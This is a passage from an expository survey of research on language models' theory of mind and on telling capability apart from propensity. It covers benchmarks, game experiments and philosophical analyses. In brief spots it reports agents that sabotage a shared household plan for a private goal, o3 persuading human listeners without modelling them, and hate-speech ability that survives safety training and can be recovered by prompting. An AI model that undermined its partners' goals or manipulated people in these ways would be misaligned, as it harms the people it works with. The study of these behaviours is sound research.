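A few stories also have debatable answers. In one, a man has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who doesn't know about it invites him to a beach volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. When told to think about awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the coworker might not know about the bite, but said it was unreasonable in any case to expect enthusiasm without allowing that the man might have reasons to decline. The official answer is that the coworker was reasonable. Claude's view is at least defensible, and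 it doesn't depend on a mistake about what the coworker knew.

Having only two options makes these results harder to interpret, because a model cannot answer that it depends on whether Mary had seen the mould, as a thoughtful person might. Gu and colleagues tried adding a third option, such as "implausible", but that didn't let the model give this answer either. Saxena and colleagues accept that free-form answers could reveal a different gap.

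These objections explain much less of the failure to predict behaviour. The question "What will Mary likely do next?" has only one sensible reading, yet GPT-4o did no better than chance on it. One of the two options mentions reporting the mould, which might hint that she has noticed it, but the hint wouldn't affect a model that relied on what Mary knew.

Gu and colleagues had people answer all three questions, with the same wording, for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less between awareness and judgement than the models' did. If the wording alone caused the models' drop, it should have misled people as well. The human scores are imprecise because each question has only one human answer, and the comparison favours people because every story had already passed three human checkers. But GPT-5's accuracy fell by more than 58 points from awareness to judgement, and neither problem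 could easily explain a difference of that size.

### Forecasting real conversations

SimpleToM's characters are invented, and all that matters about their minds is whether they know one fact. Real people's behaviour also depends on what they want and how they feel. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, April 2026) is a test that uses transcripts of real conversations in which people received counselling or emotional support, or someone tried to persuade them.

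In the inference task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of a speaker's state of mind. The questions cover beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other speaker. In the forecasting task, the model sees a profile covering all six but not the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations came next. Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation so the model could not just pick the continuation that stayed on topic. They call forecasting a test of functional theory of mind, but the task is closer to SimpleToM's applied theory of mind because the model takes no action itself.

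Most of the 14 models did well at inference but very badly at forecasting, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Across the three kinds of conversation, GPT-5 scored 93 to 95 per cent on inference and 15 to 17 per cent on forecasting. GPT-4.1 scored 93 to 94 per cent on inference and 6 to 13 per cent on forecasting. Gemini 3 Pro was the one large exception, with 98 to 99 per cent on inference and 80 to 87 per cent on forecasting.

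A professional counsellor attempted 20 forecasting questions and got them all right. An expert who had worked on the study scored 80 per cent, as did Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions. The counsellor's score shows that an expert can answer these questions, but there were only 20, all from the counselling conversations. Untrained people did not attempt the forecasting task. On inference they scored between 24 and 32 per cent, close to guessing, which Yadav and colleagues attribute partly to lapses of concentration over long, specialised transcripts. Since most people follow conversations well enough in daily life, their scores here are a poor guide to how people and models compare.

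The difficulty of the forecasting task also depends heavily on the wrong options, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble the real continuation. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with random excerpts from other conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62 and 95 per cent. As they argue, this easier version may reward matching by topic, so the higher scores don't prove that GPT-5 can forecast. But the original version may understate models' ability to forecast. People in distress often say things that don't fit neatly with their state of mind, so GPT-4o's invented continuation could look more natural than the real one. This would help to explain why so many models scored below chance. The human checkers also disagreed more about the forecasting questions than about the inference questions, and only 54 per cent of the forecasting questions survived filtering.

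Yadav and colleagues then gave two weaker models the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro had produced for each counselling question. Mistral 24B's forecasting score rose from 6 to 60 per cent and Mistral Nemo's from 7 to 49 per cent, while reasoning from GPT-5 hardly helped. They had masked mentions of the option letters, but the reasoning still ruled out the wrong continuations one by one, so the weaker models may only have followed an argument to a conclusion that Gemini had nearly stated. SimpleToM's instruction to think about awareness left the reasoning to GPT-4o, so the model's improvement there is better evidence of an ability it already had.

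### Newer models

All the SimpleToM results from Gu and colleagues come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of 2026, and Saxena and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that whether the gap persists in frontier models is an open question. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasting scores show that at least one later system could do much better on a related task, but nobody can now rerun that test on it because Google replaced the preview model in March 2026.

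Progress so far has been uneven, though newer models may well have closed the gap. The o1-preview model, released in September 2024, predicted behaviour correctly in 84.1 per cent of the SimpleToM stories. The version of o1 released that December did so in 58.8 per cent, and GPT-5, released the following year, in 64.4 per cent.

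## Acting on what other people know and want

Gu and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues asked models about people from the outside. An office assistant also has to do things. If it knows that the colleague has not opened her email since Monday, it could text her the new hours, ask the manager to speak to her in person, or send another email that she will not read. Choosing well here takes functional theory of mind, but most tests only ask questions. Anyone who uses the answers to predict how a system will behave relies on an argument like this:

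1. The system correctly reports what a partner believes or will do.
2. A system that can report this chooses its own actions in the light of it.
3. Therefore, the system will act well with the partner.

The second premise assumes that the same reasoning lies behind a system's answers and its actions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this process consistency, a term from a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, who noticed that the model could give compelling explanations that had little to do with how it had reached its answers. We usually take process consistency for granted in people. If a man tells you that his sister is allergic to nuts, you don't expect him to bake her an almond cake.

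### Scoring predictions and actions separately

Riemer and colleagues test the premise by giving a model one score for predicting its partner and another for playing against that partner. The score for prediction is the literal loss:

L = D(φ(a), φ(â))

Here a is the sequence of actions the partner took, and â is the sequence the model predicted. The function φ sets the level of description, which could be the actions themselves or the beliefs and goals behind them, and D measures how much the two descriptions differ. In the experiments, φ leaves the actions as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

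The score for playing is the functional regret, which compares the model's rewards with those of the best possible response to the same partner:

Δ = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*ₜ − rₜ)

In each round, r* is what the best response would have earned and r is what the model earned. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the partner always plays rock. Paper wins every round and earns 1. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so averages 0. Random play therefore has a regret of 1.0 per round, or 100 points over 100 rounds.

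A model could have high regret because it makes bad predictions or because it doesn't act on good ones. To separate these causes, Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If that player does well and the model does badly, the model is not using the predictions it can report.

The partners must also be chosen so that the best response to one is a bad response to another, or the test won't measure adaptation. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats a partner who always plays rock (a regret of 0), ties with one who always plays paper (a regret of 1) and loses to one who always plays scissors (a regret of 2). A player who always uses the best response to one of these partners, but faces one chosen at random, therefore has an average regret of 1.0, which makes this a demanding test of adaptation.

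### A partner who never changes

In the experiments, the partner picked one move at random and repeated it for 100 rounds. The table compares four language models with a tabular learner, a simple program that records which moves have worked well and starts with no knowledge of the game or the partner. The last column gives the regret of the imaginary player who follows the model's predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
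|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's choices almost perfectly but played about as well as random choice. It missed out on about 97 points over 100 rounds, and would have missed only about 5 if it had acted on its own predictions.

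Llama 2 and Mixtral are old open models from 2023, and their predictions were less impressive than they look. After twenty rounds of "rock", a system trained to continue text can write "rock" again without attributing any thoughts to its partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour without claiming that the models had a theory of their partner. The result still shows that a model can have accurate information about a partner and not use it.

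*Agentic Large Language Models* offers three explanations for such gaps. The system may lack the ability, have it but not use it spontaneously, or fail to connect what it works out to how it selects actions. Riemer and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 70B Instruct, a later and stronger model, helps distinguish between these explanations. They told the model its partner's next move and the payoffs. A player who always used this information would have had zero regret. Llama 3's regret was 0.238, which fell to 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward. The tabular learner did better without being told its partner's moves.

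Llama 3 did not need to infer anything about its partner, and the prompt had already highlighted the partner's move. The remaining problem was turning that information into an action, which is not specific to other minds. Someone who hears that it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home has the same problem. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

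The DeepSeek model, which had further training in step-by-step reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. It played slightly better than the tabular learner but predicted its partner correctly less than two-thirds of the time. So good actions don't prove good predictions either. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and wonder whether training for reasoning damages the ability to predict.

DeepSeek did not succeed with every partner. In rock-paper-scissors, it did much worse than the tabular learner against a partner that responded to its moves in a tit-for-tat style, with a regret of 0.906 compared with 0.224. But it did much better than the tabular learner with a similar partner in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. GPT-5's strong results against adaptive opponents in the games run by Sohail and colleagues suggest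 that newer models have less trouble with rock-paper-scissors.

### Was random play a mistake?

A game theorist might defend Llama 2 because choosing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. If both players do it, neither can gain by changing. It also guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent. Switching to paper is riskier, because an opponent who has played rock twenty times could be trying to provoke that switch.

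Riemer and colleagues reply that an equilibrium strategy protects against the worst possible opponent, while language models mostly deal with people and programs that are nothing like that. They concede that the strategy would be ideal in a closed system of AI players that all play optimally. But a cautious player gives up many points against a partner with a simple habit, and by the fiftieth round the risk that the habit is a trap is small compared with that loss.

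The defence also fails for games in which the players' interests overlap. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player whose partner always picks the same option should match it, because a mismatch hurts both players and protects neither. Mixtral predicted 97.3 per cent of its partner's moves in this game, but its regret was 2.055 per round, compared with 0.216 if it had followed its predictions.

Another objection is that some systems only advise. If the manager just wants to know whether the colleague has heard about her new hours, a correct report is enough. Riemer and colleagues agree that literal theory of mind may be enough for such uses, but point out that people usually want a recommendation too. They also expect people to decide how much freedom to give a system by how reliable it seems, so high scores on belief questions could lead people to give it more freedom than it can handle.

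Functional theory of mind, on this definition, is skill at getting what one wants from a particular partner, so a model can have low regret while treating its partner badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Against a partner who always cooperates, the strategy with no regret is to betray them every time, and a model that cooperated in return would score worse.

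Everyday requests are harder to score than games because the right action depends on what the speaker meant. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose what characters would do next in 200 simulated scenes. In one, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, this is a request. If both people know, and each knows that the other knows, it is more likely a real question about whether the window still opens. They report that the model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. But in three of the five versions of each scene, the expected action depends only on whether the listener knows about the obstacle, so a correct choice there would be weak evidence that the model had considered the speaker.

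### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks they can complete only by cooperating. Two to four agents, usually three, share a simulated house and have to leave it in a certain state, for example with a bowl on a particular table and the fridge open. Each agent has some private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know where the bowl belongs, while only another can reach it.

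Juneja and colleagues use a formal notation to specify who needs to know what. K_a(φ) means that agent a knows the fact φ, and K_a(K_b(φ)) means that a knows that b knows φ. The tasks use up to three levels of this nesting. The functional score comes from checking the physical state of the house after the agents finish. The literal score comes from the agents' answers to questions about one another's knowledge, such as what state a partner thinks the fridge is in.

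An agent might also fail for practical reasons, for example because it cannot find the fridge. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with everyone's secrets revealed to every agent, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information. For the real test, they allowed twice as many turns and messages.

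The control shows that informed agents can do the tasks, but failures in the real test may not all come from neglecting a partner's viewpoint, because agents with private information also have more to plan and remember. Juneja and colleagues accept that, for weaker models, the test needs to separate physical skill from coordination more clearly.

#### How the agents failed

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen. It spent its early turns on other jobs. A second agent, who knew only where the frame was, guessed and told a third to put it in cabinet 40. The first agent did not send the right number until turn 16, when the others had used up their messages and time had almost run out. Agents withheld an important fact in this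 way in seven of the 40 failures.

In four cases, agents wasted their limited messages. One agent knew which table a glass belonged on and could contact only one partner. It first tried to message someone else, which the software blocked, and then used its one successful message to tell its partner that a chest needed closing. Other agents asked partners to do things in rooms the partners could not enter.

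Some of the remaining cases are weaker evidence. In eight of them, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that a partner knew about it. For example, one agent opened the fridge and told nobody. Because the software scores only the state of the house, failing to mention the fridge cannot by itself have caused the failure. Juneja and colleagues also count agents that sabotaged the shared plan for a private goal. In their example, the shared goal was to have the fridge open, but one agent's private goal was to have it closed. When that agent closed the fridge, it may have understood its partners and been following its own instructions.

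#### Comparing the scores

According to the abstract of *EnactToM*, all seven models scored 0.0 per cent on the harder half of the tasks while averaging 45.0 per cent on the belief questions. The first score is stricter because it counts only tasks that a model completed in all three attempts, while the second is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in one attempt in twenty would complete all three attempts on only about one task in 8,000, so it would almost certainly score zero.

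The table gives the average over single attempts for both tasks and beliefs, in per cent. Three of the models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2) had incomplete runs, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures.

| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: beliefs | Hard: tasks | Hard: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
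| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

On the hard tasks, a fair comparison still shows a gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them. Gemini-Pro answered 63.3 per cent of the belief questions correctly but completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks. On the standard tasks, it did better at acting (39.2 per cent) than at reporting (27.5 per cent), and the average across the seven models was about 19 per cent for both.

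The hard tasks were also meant to be hard to complete. A coding agent wrote all the tasks, using existing ones as examples. Current models had failed 80 per cent of the examples used for the standard set and 90 per cent of those used for the hard set. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, but not for difficult belief questions, and every model scored higher on the belief questions in the hard set. Missing attempts may help to explain DeepSeek's rise from zero, but not Gemini-Pro's rise from 27.5 to 63.3 per cent. The gap on the hard tasks is therefore partly due to easier belief questions.

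The selection does not fully explain the lower scores on the hard tasks. Gemini-Pro and o3 also did much worse on them, although neither was among the models whose failures supplied the examples. Each set has only 40 tasks, attempted three times, so small differences between models mean little.

The safest conclusion is that reporting what others know or want and acting on it are separate abilities, and that which comes first depends on the task. This is enough to refute the second premise, but it does not show that models generally know what their partners believe and fail to use it. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test based on failures in systems of several cooperating models, repeats the 0 per cent figure without the averages. It is more careful about causes, and acknowledges that many coordination failures may come from faulty protocols or tools and have nothing to do with what a partner knows.

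### Persuasion without a plan

Good reports do not guarantee good actions, but good results may at least show that a system has understood its partner. Persuasion seems a promising test, since an argument that suits one listener may fail with another. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with a two-player game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

The persuader must get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring a different proposal. Learning two of the missing effects would win the listener over, but learning the other two would make a third proposal look best. The persuader therefore loses by revealing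 either nothing or everything.

Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by revealing n pieces at random, with repeats allowed:

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two harmful pieces. The second is the chance that both helpful pieces come up among the seven that remain. The result peaks at about 7.5 per cent, when n is six.

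The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in half of the conditions, and had to find out by asking in the rest. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and switched proposals only when new information made another one better by its own values. People played the listener in the second experiment, using assigned values, and in the third, using their own. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

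| Listener | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | People, mind hidden | People, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6 | 65 | 29 | 22 |
| People with assigned values | 51 | 66 | 34 | 35 |
| People with their own values | 43 | 94 | 37 | 54 |

When o3 had to discover the program's beliefs and values for itself, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many pieces of information (5.3 against 2.5), which made it likely to reveal something harmful. But under the same conditions it persuaded about half of the human listeners while asking them almost nothing, averaging 0.4 questions per game with listeners who had assigned values.

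To find out how o3 had done this, Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational program would have chosen after each conversation with a human listener. In the games with assigned values and hidden minds, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time, so o3's success with people must have come mostly from something other than choosing the right facts for the listener.

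The listeners' behaviour was part of the explanation. They volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good they could choose the one the persuader wanted, whereas the program kept its original choice. They were not simply making mistakes, since in the experiment with assigned values their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better 19 per cent of the time. When listeners had their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

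So if an assistant persuades the colleague to accept the new hours, that doesn't show it understood her objection. She may have agreed because she is accommodating, or because the assistant sent her many reasons.

Moore and colleagues think that people have a causal model of other minds, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive strategies. They acknowledge other explanations, including poor planning over several steps, difficulty tracking what had come up in the conversation, and a program that was unnaturally unhelpful by human standards. Their account is also complicated by o3's 65 per cent success rate when it could see the program's beliefs and values. To win, o3 had to work out which facts would change the choice of a listener with those beliefs and values, and it succeeded about three times as often as people did. This suggests that o3 could use a viewpoint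 it was given but had trouble finding one out.

The experiments with human listeners were small. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice did not match the values they had reported. The 94 per cent score comes from only 18 games. o3 did better than people when listeners' knowledge and preferences were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant.

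### People also fail to use what they know

People did not always use what they knew about the listener either. Seeing the program's beliefs and values did not improve their results. When the listener was a person with assigned values and hidden mental states, people's disclosures would have persuaded the program 2 per cent of the time, the same as o3's. Yet they had won 29 per cent of their games against the program, so they could plan around a listener's beliefs when nothing else would work. Moore and colleagues suggest that such planning takes effort and that people avoid it when they can.

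Keysar, Lin and Barr found a more surprising lapse in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003). A participant hid an object in a bag without a second person, the director, knowing what it was. The director then told the participant which objects to move around a grid of shelves. Suppose the bag contained a roll of tape, and both people could see a cassette tape. When the director asked for "the tape", she had to mean the cassette. Participants knew she was unaware of the roll, but they often thought she meant it, and some tried to move the bag. This happened even when they believed she was wrong about what the bag contained.

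Later researchers have disputed how much these experiments show about theory of mind. The hidden object usually fits the director's words better than the visible one, so it would attract attention whatever the participant thought about her. Also in 2003, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell used hidden and visible objects that fitted equally well. Listeners then favoured the visible one from very early on, though the hidden one still distracted them. Paula Rubio-Fernández argued in 2017 that the task may test selective attention, since a participant can succeed by ignoring everything the director cannot see, without thinking about her beliefs.

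Even on the more generous readings, adults do not apply what they know about a partner perfectly, so process consistency is a matter of degree in people too. But their errors follow a pattern that Llama 2's did not. Participants sometimes chose a wrong answer that their own knowledge made tempting, whereas Llama 2 failed to choose paper without any comparable source of error.

An office assistant could easily face the participants' problem, because it often knows more than the people it deals with. Suppose the colleague, who still hasn't heard that her hours have changed, writes that she will be in "at the usual time". She means her old hours. An assistant that has just updated the rota could explain this if asked, but still book her first meeting according to her new hours.

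## The difference between capability and propensity

An assistant that can explain what the colleague means by "the usual time" but still books her meeting by the new rota seems to have an ability it isn't using. It isn't obvious what an unused ability is, and philosophers have long discussed a simpler version of this problem, often using the example of a glass.

Calling a wine glass fragile means that it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough, which can be true even if nobody ever does. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. An apple's colour is different because we can see it just by looking.

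Voudouris and colleagues class capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, and adopt three requirements for dispositions from the philosophical literature. First, something about the glass, together with something about the blow, must cause it to break. Second, fragility must come in degrees. Third, one glass can be more fragile than another even if nobody has hit them equally hard. Meeting these requirements doesn't depend on anyone knowing the mechanism. You can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing any chemistry, and the number of steps at which a model starts getting sums wrong without looking inside it.

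They write a disposition as a probability:

p(v | π, θ)

A disposition can be described by the probability of a behaviour v, given the situation π and the system θ. Researchers measure it by keeping the system the same, changing the situation and recording how the probability changes. Whether a glass breaks, for example, depends mostly on the force of the blow. For an AI system, π includes the demands of the task, which matter for capabilities, and the incentives, which matter for propensities.

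### A worked example

Suppose v is a draft notice that allows for the colleague's school run. The demand is how hard it is to find out about the school run, and the incentive is how the manager reacted when the assistant raised problems before. The table gives invented percentages of drafts that allow for the school run.

| Where the assistant can learn of the school run | Manager was grateful | Manager never reacted | Manager complained |
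|---|---|---|---|
| A note in the staff file | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Two emails it must combine | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Months of requests to leave before three | 40 | 20 | 4 |

The figures decrease down each column because the task gets harder, which reflects the assistant's capability. They decrease across each row because the manager gets less welcoming, which reflects its propensity.

The 40 per cent figure appears twice, for different reasons. With a grateful manager, the assistant always tries to allow for the colleague but can rarely work out the school run from old requests. With a manager who never reacted, it can usually combine the two emails but tries only half the time. Someone who saw only one of these cells could not tell whether the assistant lacked the ability or often didn't try.

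The average of all nine cells is 37 per cent, the kind of figure used as a benchmark score. Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to an absurd way of measuring the temperature of tea. Someone dips several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands into the cup, finds that five of the eight react, and reports the tea's temperature as 62.5 per cent. The number would tend to rise with hotter tea, but it also depends on what was dipped. Similarly, the assistant's score would rise if the test included more managers who were grateful.

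The invented figures are tidier than real ones would be, because the manager's mood affects only how often the assistant tries, and the source of the information affects only how often it succeeds. In a real system, a complaint might also make the assistant read the emails less carefully. The two factors would still be distinct, but a researcher would have to vary both to see how they interact.

### Which system has the disposition?

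Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers must say which system they are measuring. They give the example of a fragile glass in a padded box, which may survive a fall that would otherwise have broken it. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are less fragile. Similarly, a language model might be able to produce dangerous instructions while a product built on it never displays any, because a filter blocks them. The filter may fail, just as a hard enough shake can break the glass inside the box, so safety testers have reason to examine both the model and the product.

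Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, consider a filter that works perfectly. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. They compare the model to a person who can break vases in general but can't break one wrapped in thick, well-secured bubble wrap.

Harding and Sharadin also define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function that takes a list of word fragments and scores each possible next fragment. They treat the prompt, the method for choosing among high-scoring fragments and any filters as background conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything that stays the same in every test may as well count as part of the model.

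Whether an instruction counts as part of the system or part of its situation can change what counts as a propensity. Suppose an office has given its assistant a standing instruction to check how each notice affects the colleague who receives it. If the instruction is part of the system, then the system has a propensity to consider the colleague. If it is part of the situation, the model considers her only when told to. Two testers could agree about every draft and still disagree about whether the system has this propensity. The colleague has most reason to care about how the model behaves with the instruction, because the two together produce her notice, while a developer who wants to reuse the model elsewhere needs to know how it behaves without the instruction.

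### What it means for a model to try

Under the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, a person can do something if she would do it were she to choose or try to. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to AI, proposing that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

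They include trying because a system can succeed by accident. They imagine a man called Kevin who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. His success does not show that he can detect forgeries if he has memorised the answers for these particular vases, or if he is really separating battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be battered. Similarly, a model told to answer "57" to any question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without adding anything.

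Harding and Sharadin say a language model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This is a weaker sense of "trying" than the usual one, which we normally associate with having intentions. They suggest testing for it by checking that the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is adding should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign.

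In the shift notice example, the colleague's new shift ends at four, which conflicts with her three o'clock pickup but might not conflict with one at five. If the assistant is trying to allow for her situation, its draft should change when the pickup moves to five, but not when the font of the staff file changes. An assistant that puts the same line about family commitments in every notice fails this test.

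An inconsiderate assistant could also pass the test, since one that timed bad news to coincide with the pickup would respond to the change too. The tester would need to make further changes to distinguish accommodating her from exploiting her.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. In some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves nothing for the second part of the test. Researchers also cannot use outputs alone to distinguish two tasks that would always produce the same outputs, so they may have to look at a model's internal processing.

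If researchers can identify a model's attempts, Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring capability from those attempts alone. Suppose the assistant writes 100 notices using the two emails. For the manager who never reacted, it tries 50 times and succeeds 40 times, a success rate of 80 per cent. Its success rate per attempt is the same for the grateful manager, so discarding the drafts in which it did not try gives the same measure of capability for both. For the manager who complained, only ten attempts remain, and eight successes out of ten are much weaker evidence. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims about a model that tries in only a narrow range of cases.

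#### Changing attempts without changing ability

This account helps explain what different kinds of prompting and training do. Harding and Sharadin argue that putting worked examples before a question gets a model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. But a single prompt may have both effects, as the SimpleToM instruction to think step by step about awareness probably did for GPT-4o.

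Training on human preferences can also make a model far less likely to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves the ability in place, since a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring the hate speech back. They suggest testers should often measure and report how likely a model is to try something, as well as whether it can succeed. This likelihood is a propensity in Voudouris and colleagues' terms.

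The hardest case for the conditional analysis is a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. It might still succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that the training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value here. They suggest amending the analysis so that a model can do something only if it could succeed by attempting an action practically available to it. They measure practical availability by how likely the model is to perform the action.

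The amendment gives the intuitive answer, but it blurs the distinction between capability and propensity. How likely a model is to perform an action depends largely on propensity, so under the amendment a strong enough aversion counts as an inability. This matters little in ordinary cases, since an assistant that takes the colleague into account in a tenth of its drafts is clearly able to do so. But when a system would never try under any conditions, there may be no sharp boundary between the two concepts.

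### When more of a tendency is worse

Greater ability normally makes success more likely. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for use with intelligence and attainment tests, expresses this in a formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

P is the chance of success, θ is the ability of the person or system, and b is the difficulty of the question. The chance of success never falls as ability increases. It is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, 88 per cent when ability is two points higher, and 12 per cent when ability is two points lower.

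AI researchers often estimate a system's ability and a question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that a question then counts as difficult only because many systems failed it, which does not explain why they failed. The estimates can also shift when researchers add stronger systems to the comparison, although a system's ability does not depend on which others took the test. The objection does not apply if researchers have an independent account of what makes a question difficult.

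Many propensities need a different curve because too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 (worth $15 on average), and a 1 per cent chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A system that is too averse to risk takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a system between these extremes makes the best choice, which is the 50 per cent chance of $30.

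#### The two-sided formula

Their model gives each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a system is likely to succeed if its propensity θ falls between them:

P = σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ)) / σ(kr)²

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. Dividing by σ(kr)², where r is half the distance between the limits, makes the chance of success exactly 1 at the midpoint.

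The number k controls how steeply the curve falls. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set it to a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the basic steepness for the question. This makes the curve steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance of success close to one half at the limits.

In the gambling example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If a is 1, a system at −1 always succeeds. The chance of success falls to about 90 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at 1 and 4 per cent at 3. It falls in the same way below −1, as the system becomes more reckless.

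The limits depend on what is at stake. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that prefers red objects and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly. They also distinguish questions that need an unbiased answer from questions that the bias cannot affect. A bias about age might not affect adding up hours on a rota, but deciding who gets the late shift requires having no such bias.

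As the upper limit approaches infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary capability curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues present this as a way to put capabilities and propensities in one framework. But we can also remove the lower limit, which would suit a propensity that is always harmful, such as a tendency to leak passwords. So a propensity doesn't have to have a two-sided curve. We still need the distinction between demands and incentives, or something like it, to say what the curve measures.

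#### Do propensities improve predictions?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on twelve language models and four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity, so that failures would reflect tendencies more than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated the limits for each question from a written scale of −3 to +3. The language models answered with no special prompt and with seven prompts that pushed them towards different points on the scale.

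In most cases, the measured propensities followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. There were exceptions, such as a model called Nemo, whose introversion correlated only weakly with the prompts (0.12). The models also differed without any prompt. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

The high correlations show that the method can detect a tendency that researchers have introduced through a prompt. They are weaker evidence that the model has a stable character, since the prompt specified how it should behave. Each prompt in effect creates a new combination of model and instructions with its own score, so it is again unclear whether the disposition belongs to the model or to the combination.

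A more demanding test was whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, using ratings of the 18 kinds of ability each question required. They then added ratings of the propensities involved. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (successes always ranked above failures).

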